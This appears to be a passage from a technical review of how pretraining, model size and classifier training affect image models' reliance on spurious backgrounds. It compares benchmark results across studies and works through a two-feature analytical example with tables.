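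The same distinction applies to unusual backgrounds. A good score partly reflects memorization if the web dataset contains the same gull as the test image, but it is what better data should produce if the dataset contains many other gulls on land, from which the model could learn to separate gulls from water. Neither study tested Waterbirds, so the size of each effect there is unknown. Duplicates probably affect CounterAnimal less, since Wang and colleagues used the latest photographs on iNaturalist, many of which may be newer than the pretraining data.

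### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies' findings on data size largely agree when compared over the same range. LAION-400M and LAION-2B give similar results on both UrbanCars and CounterAnimal. The correlation Sarridis and colleagues found probably comes largely from much smaller datasets, and CounterAnimal shows the same effect at those sizes. On its hard photographs, a ViT-B/16 scored 44.1% when trained on 140 million DataComp pairs and 64.2% when trained on 1.4 billion. Both benchmarks are consistent with large gains up to several hundred million pairs and small gains after that, unless the quality or source of the data also changes.

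The conflict over model size depends more on which models each study included. The LAION-2B models appear in both:

| LAION-2B model | CounterAnimal, hard (%) | CounterAnimal drop (points) | CelebA WGA (%) | UrbanCars WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 81.1 | 67.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 83.3 | 72.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 84.4 | 48.8 |
| ViT-G/14 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
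| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 87.6 | 78.4 |

The largest model is the best in every column. The main exception to the trend is ViT-H, which does badly on UrbanCars. Its results on CounterAnimal, CelebA and COVAR are normal for its size, so its low score probably comes more from the urban and country labels than from a general reliance on context.

The negative average effect of size in Sarridis and colleagues' study came from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Results from COVAR weakly support the pattern in SigLIP 2. The SO400M model made background-driven errors on 9.3% of images with changed backgrounds, compared with 7.1% for a smaller base model. But the base model used 384-pixel images and SO400M used 224-pixel ones, so resolution could explain the difference.

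The wording of the labels is another reason to be cautious about UrbanCars. With Sarridis and colleagues' general terms, such as "sedan" and "truck", models trained on OpenAI's data averaged 48.7% WGA. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* instead used the names of individual car models, then sorted them into urban and country cars. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 87.2% with these names, and its much weaker ResNet-50 scored 64.8%. Removing the background and the second object, without using the correct labels to choose the outline, raised ViT-L/14's score to 95.2%. The general terms may cause more of the errors in the worst group than the misleading cues do. This fits the suggestion that class preference causes some of the large swings between similar models, though a proper test would require running both sets of names on the same matched models.

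*From What to How* compared class images with spurious distractors using the AUROC, the probability that a random image of the class scores higher than a random distractor. Class preference doesn't affect this measure, because adding a constant to a class's score raises the scores of class images and distractors equally. The larger CLIP models had higher AUROCs, but they were also better at telling images of the class from images of unrelated classes, so some of the gain may reflect better recognition in general rather than less reliance on spurious features.

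## When pretraining makes the object easier to learn than the background

Benchmarks can show that one model handles unusual backgrounds better than another, but not why. One possible explanation is that networks tend to learn easy cues before hard ones. If pretraining makes the object easier to learn than the background, the model should rely more on the object after later training. A larger model would then help only if its extra capacity made the object easier to learn relative to the background.

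### Predictivity and availability

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient training to learn simple cues first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) measured it on Waterbirds in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. While training a ResNet-50, they regularly recorded its average output for landbirds on land, for the same birds without the background, and for the backgrounds alone. The output settled much sooner for the backgrounds than for the birds.

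How easy a cue is to learn differs from how useful it is. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) define a feature's *predictivity* as the probability that the feature alone gives the right label, and its *availability* as how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built synthetic datasets in which they could vary the two separately, for example by multiplying one feature by a larger number to make it more available.

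How easily a network could detect a feature sometimes outweighed how well that feature predicted the label. In one setting, the core feature was 90% predictive and the spurious one 85%, but the spurious one was 64 times as strong, and networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks with only linear units. None of these networks were pretrained, so the result is a reason to doubt that extra layers alone reduce reliance on spurious features.

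Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for a two-layer ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's strength and $\mu$ is the distance of each class's average from zero along that feature. Because $\mu$ determines how predictive the feature is, the network can be more sensitive to a strong feature than to a weaker but more predictive one.

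They also found this bias in photographs. When they made the background more predictive in a version of Waterbirds, a ResNet-18's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, and removing its color each raised accuracy on those images. ImageNet-pretrained models behaved similarly, so pretraining doesn't automatically make the bird the more available cue.

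However, pretraining can change which cue a network learns first. *Representation biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which pretraining a network on the harder of two features narrowed the gap in how strongly it represented them, but didn't close it. The order of learning explains only part of this gap, because networks also represent simple and complex features in different patterns.

### A two-feature example

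A very small embedding is enough to show how this could work. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let $a$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. The embedding has one number for the object and one for the background:

$$x = (\alpha y,\; \beta a).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly the encoder represents the object and the background. The object and background agree in most training images, but $a = -y$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, which we call the exceptions.

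1. A linear classifier starts with both weights at zero, so it has no preference for either class.
2. The first gradient step moves each weight in proportion to the average of the label times that feature. This average is $\alpha$ for the object. For the background it is $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta$, because the exceptions cancel part of the correlation.
3. On a new exception, the object contributes $\alpha \times \alpha$ towards the right answer and the background contributes $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta \times \beta$ towards the wrong one.

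Apart from a positive factor for the size of the step, the score for the right answer is

$$\alpha^2 - (1-2\varepsilon)\beta^2.$$

Each strength appears squared because it affects both how fast the weight grows and how much that weight changes the score. With 5% exceptions, as in Waterbirds, the results are:

| Object strength α | Background strength β | Score on an exception | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
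| 1 | 2 | −2.6 | Wrong |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Right |
| 2 | 4 | −10.4 | Wrong |

Doubling the object's strength corrects the prediction, but doubling the background's strength as well makes it wrong again, so an encoder that represents everything more strongly is no better by this measure. For the prediction to be correct, the object needs about 95% of the background's strength. More exceptions would also help, but with the strengths in the first row, they would have to make up over 37.5% of the training images.

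Fazla and Hashemi proved a more general version for wide neural networks, assuming that separate parts of the network process the object and the background. If the background's strength, discounted for exceptions, exceeds the object's, the loss on exceptions rises at the start of training while the loss on other images falls. They also allowed the strengths to vary between images, so the loss on an exception with a clearly visible bird and a faint background can fall from the start, even if the loss on most exceptions does not.

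### What changes with longer training

The first training step is a poor predictor of a fully trained classifier's weights. As training continues, the classifier becomes confident about the ordinary images, which then have little effect on its weights. The exceptions still have a high loss, so they begin to reduce the background's weight.

With the strengths in the first row and a learning rate of 0.1, the background's weight peaks after about 100 steps, and the model starts classifying the exceptions correctly after a little over 200. Doubling both strengths produces the same sequence of predictions four times as fast. An encoder with stronger features could therefore look more robust after a fixed number of steps, even if it favors the object over the background no more than a weaker encoder does.

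If training continues indefinitely, the classifier's direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. If the training set contains any exceptions, that direction gives no weight to the background, however strong the two features are. If it contains none, the direction gives weight to both features and a new exception gets the score $\alpha^2-\beta^2$, so the prediction is right only if the object is stronger than the background.

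This favorable result depends on the embedding having only two numbers. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands, and Sagawa and colleagues argued that a classifier can use them to memorize the exceptions while following the background. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that a maximum-margin linear classifier can depend more on a spurious feature than on a core feature, even when the core feature determines the label perfectly.

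### When the object is hard to recognize

Real encoders also make mistakes about the object. Suppose that the object's number is $\alpha(y+\sigma n)$, where $n$ is standard normal noise, and that the background's number is still exact. With enough training data, logistic regression converges to the rule

$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}(y+\sigma n) + a\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The strengths of the features no longer matter, because training gives a weak feature a larger weight to compensate. The result now depends on the noise in the object feature and the share of exceptions. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that trained linear models have little availability bias. A penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, would make the strengths matter again.

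| Noise σ | Exceptions in training (%) | Accuracy using only the object (%) | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy on exceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 84.1 | 99.3 | 31.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 89.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Halving the noise raises accuracy on exceptions by almost 58 points but accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a point. Pretraining that makes birds easier to identify could therefore greatly improve worst-group accuracy while barely changing the average. Training the classifier in the first row for longer will not help, because using the background is the best way to reduce its average loss.

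The last row uses the same noisy embedding as the first, but half of the training images are exceptions. The background then does not predict the label, so the classifier ignores it. Accuracy on exceptions rises from 32% to 84% without any change to the encoder.

### Zero-shot use

In zero-shot use, the classifier's weights come from the text embeddings of the class names. Let $\tau$ be how far the texts for "waterbird" and "landbird" differ along the object feature, and $\kappa$ how far they differ along the background feature. The score for the right answer on an exception is

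$$\alpha\tau - \beta\kappa.$$

The task's $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear. Captions determine $\tau$ and $\kappa$ during pretraining, so any exceptions must come from the pretraining data. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the model is right when the class names differ more along the object feature than along the background feature. A stronger object feature still helps, unless the same pretraining strengthens the link between the class names and their usual backgrounds just as much.

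### Retraining only the last layer

The example predicts that a model could fail on unusual backgrounds even though its embedding contains enough information to recognize the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. They train a network on the task as usual, exceptions and all.
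2. They discard its last layer, the linear classifier on top of the embedding.
3. They train a new last layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. To get equal numbers, they keep every image from the smallest group and a random selection from the others.
4. They repeat the third step on ten random selections and average the weights.

This raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. As with the smallest DINOv2 model, the embeddings already contained most of the necessary information. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, fell by about four points on both datasets, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that is usually right.

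In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues varied the share of exceptions in the training data. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on full images and on images of birds against plain gray.

| Backgrounds that match the bird in training (%) | WGA, full images (%) | WGA, gray background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 | 38.4 | 94.0 |

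The model trained without exceptions did very badly on full images but almost as well as the others on images with the background removed. The network's outputs for full images were also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background separately, as the two-feature example assumes.

The bird features could have come from pretraining, since ImageNet contains many birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained from scratch on images with two halves. The spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The core feature, in the bottom half, was a coat or dress, a car or truck, or one of two digits that are harder to tell apart than 0 and 1.

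When the halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy on the original images was 0%. A new linear classifier could still recover the harder digits and the clothing from the embedding with high accuracy, but not cars and trucks, the hardest pair. When the halves disagreed in 1% of training images, it recovered all three almost as well as a network trained on the core feature alone. Simplicity bias can therefore stop a network from learning the core feature, but only when there are no such exceptions and the difference in difficulty is large.

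Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. Training the new classifier on features from every layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Low accuracy after ordinary last-layer retraining is therefore weak evidence that the encoder never detected the object.

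### Pretraining and the quality of features

Last-layer retraining also lets researchers compare encoders without the effect of a biased classifier. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare ordinary training with the worst-group method GroupDRO. On Waterbirds, the model from ordinary training scored 68.8% before retraining and 91.1% after, while the GroupDRO model scored 90.6% before and 90.0% after. GroupDRO had mainly improved the last-layer weights, and its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

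Pretraining improved the features much more on Waterbirds than on CelebA. After last-layer retraining, a ResNet-50 that started from random weights scored 56% on Waterbirds, while versions with four kinds of ImageNet pretraining scored at least 85%. On CelebA, the network that started from random weights scored 86%, and the pretrained versions scored 87% to 89%. The CelebA training set is more than 30 times as large as the Waterbirds one, so a network has a better chance of learning the necessary features from the task itself.

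The best encoder was a large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k (which Izmailov and colleagues call ImageNet-22k) and then ImageNet-1k. It scored 88.9% on Waterbirds after ordinary fine-tuning and 97.2% with a new last layer. The encoder combines a modern architecture, a large model and more pretraining data, so its scores don't measure the separate effect of each.

Most of the information needed for Waterbirds comes from pretraining. The same ConvNeXt architecture, pretrained only on ImageNet-21k, reached 94.0% with a new last layer and no fine-tuning of the encoder, and 94.3% with fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21k includes many of the Waterbirds bird types among its classes, and they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. A high score may show that the encoder had already learned those birds, and it doesn't guarantee that the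 encoder would separate a less familiar object from its background.

The limits are clearer on CelebA. Across 78 models, those with higher average accuracy almost always had higher WGA after last-layer retraining, but this held only partly under ordinary training. There, the best WGA was only 51%, from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. A much larger ConvNeXt had higher average accuracy and better features but did not have higher WGA. So even when a better encoder contains more information about hair color, ordinary training can still produce a classifier that relies heavily on gender. Pham and colleagues similarly found that larger ResNets did no better on CelebA.

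### Bias in the task's own data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to kinds of image missing from the task's training data, but does not correct bias within those data. A model trained on daytime photographs may do better at night because of pretraining. If 90% of the cats in its training data are indoors, pretraining will not stop the model from using an indoor background as a cue for cats.

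Their theorem concerns logistic regression. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can change the weights only in directions in which those inputs vary. If the training inputs span a subspace $W$, and the loss has a minimum, training from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \operatorname{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the task's data, and the second is the part of the initial weights that training does not change. In the example with cats, the data contain indoor and outdoor images, so training overwrites the weight the pretrained model gave to the room. The images do not vary between day and night, so training leaves the pretrained weight for lighting unchanged.

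Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned two pretrained ViT-B/32 models, one of them CLIP. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness when the test images were upside down or had a tint that never appeared in training. It gave almost none when a tint matched the label in training but not in testing, or when class frequencies changed.

This does not necessarily conflict with the large gains on Waterbirds that Mehta and colleagues and Ghosal and Li reported for bigger pretraining datasets, because the theorem assumes that the input features are fixed and that pretraining changes only the initial weights. Pretraining that produces a better encoder changes the features themselves. In the two-feature example, this means a different $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\sigma$, so the same biased data can lead to a different classifier.

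Whether pretraining appears to help also depends on the measure. Effective robustness measures only the improvement beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, while worst-group accuracy (WGA) includes all of it. Pretraining could therefore raise accuracy on exceptions by many points without increasing effective robustness.

Bias and extrapolation are also harder to separate than the theorem suggests. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a test image in that group may show a species or pose that none of the 56 did. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that pretrained models may generalize better from a few counterexamples, and count this as extrapolation. By that definition, much of the gain on Waterbirds could fit their rule.

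They also conclude that larger models can't overcome dataset bias, but their controlled experiments used only one model size. They did test 55 pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet. The highest effective robustness was 1.8 points. But ImageNet-V2 has no known spurious feature, so this test provides little evidence about whether size reduces reliance on spurious features.

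Their most practical result came from fine-tuning CLIP on CelebA. Fine-tuning on the full dataset gave little effective robustness. They then took 32 photographs of women and edited a copy of each to change the hair from blond to another color or the reverse. In the resulting 64 images, only hair color predicted the label. Fine-tuning on these images produced a more robust model than fine-tuning on the full dataset of over 160,000. The small set contained no men, but the pretrained model could apply what it learned to men as well. A model trained from scratch on edited photographs was also robust, but it needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

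Pretraining and last-layer retraining can complement each other. When models were tested on satellite images from later years and underrepresented regions, the two methods corrected largely different errors, and using both gave the best result.

### Object and background in CLIP's embeddings

The two-feature example treats an embedding as the sum of an object part and a background part. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested how well this describes real encoders. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes, then compared each scene's embedding $v_{ab}$ with the sum of the embeddings of the object $v_a$ and the background $v_b$:

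$$S = \cos(v_{ab},\; v_a + v_b).$$

A score of 1 means that the scene's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the sum.

| Encoder | S, base model | S, large model |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k labels | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k labels | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Models trained on captions come closest to representing an image as a simple sum of its object and background, and model size makes almost no difference. By this measure, at least, larger models don't separate objects from backgrounds any better than smaller ones, although Liu and colleagues assumed that stronger encoders would.

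The scores probably overstate the differences between encoders. CLIP's image embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, which raises the cosine similarity between any two. Three unrelated images with pairwise similarities of 0.7 would score 0.76. A high score also doesn't indicate robustness. DINOv2 has the lowest score here, yet its linear probes did much better on Waterbirds than OpenCLIP's. If an embedding is a sum of object and background, a classifier can use the background as easily as the object.

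Zaazou and Thomas's Waterbirds results depend heavily on the classifier. All scores below are for frozen base-size encoders.

| How they classified the birds | CLIP, WGA (%) | SigLIP 2, WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Linear probe, 5% exceptions | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Linear probe, no exceptions | 24.5 | 21.9 |
| New last layer, balanced groups | 91.3 | 92.2 |

With either encoder, a linear classifier trained on balanced data recognizes more than nine in ten birds in the worst group. When every bird in the training data appears on its usual background, a classifier trained on the same embeddings scores far below zero-shot classification, so training on the task increased the model's dependence on backgrounds.

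Better pretraining data didn't prevent this. Zaazou and Thomas trained probes without exceptions on four CLIP models of the same size, pretrained on data from LAION, OpenAI, MetaCLIP and DataComp, and WGA was between 19.6% and 22.3% for all four. But probes on the larger DINOv2 models scored nearly 80% on cats and dogs after training with no exceptions. That was a different task, but the result suggests that DINOv2 represents animals strongly enough for a probe to use them even when the background is perfectly predictive.

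Treating the embedding as a sum also suggests a way to remove the background. Zaazou and Thomas paste the same bird onto many random backgrounds and average the embeddings, which keeps the bird's part and cancels the differences between backgrounds. They then fine-tune the encoder to give the bird this average embedding on any background, which in effect reduces $\beta$ without changing $\alpha$.

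A linear probe on the resulting CLIP encoder reached 92.1% WGA when trained with 5% exceptions and 91.8% when trained with none. The method requires outlines of the objects, and it makes the encoder worse at recognizing scenes. Part of the benefit comes from training on birds pasted onto random backgrounds. Ordinary training on the same images, followed by a probe trained without exceptions, reached 71.4%.

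### When to expect each outcome

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a model and the labels it fails to predict. A complex feature lengthens the description of the model, so it is worth using only if it shortens the description of the labels by more. This saving grows with more data, and in experiments on partly synthetic data, models moved from simple features to complex ones in the predicted order. Even so, more task data will not necessarily make a model switch from the background to the object. Pretraining could make the switch happen with less task data, since a model that already has a bird detector needs little added description to use it.

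Simplicity bias can also help. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a pixel to images of handwritten digits at a position that revealed the label. They compared stochastic gradient descent, which learns strong features first, with Muon, a newer training method that learns features at more equal rates. When the pixel was faint, models trained with gradient descent relied on the digit for longer and were more accurate on images without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. If pretraining makes the object a stronger cue than the background, the usual preference for strong cues should therefore protect the model. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly finds that models tend to do better when their level of simplicity bias suits the task.

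The table sets out what the two-feature example implies for each use of a pretrained model.

| Use of the model | What decides accuracy on exceptions | Better pretraining should help if it |
|---|---|---|
| Short training on the task | Strength of the object relative to the background | Strengthens the object more than the background |
| Long training, some exceptions | Noise in the object feature, number of exceptions and room to memorize them | Makes the object easier to identify reliably |
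| Long training, no exceptions | Strength and noise of the object feature compared with the background | Makes the object the stronger and clearer cue |
| New last layer on balanced data | Whether the embedding contains the object | Teaches object features that the task needs |
| Zero-shot | Strength of both features and how far the class names imply a background | Strengthens the object or weakens the link between names and backgrounds |
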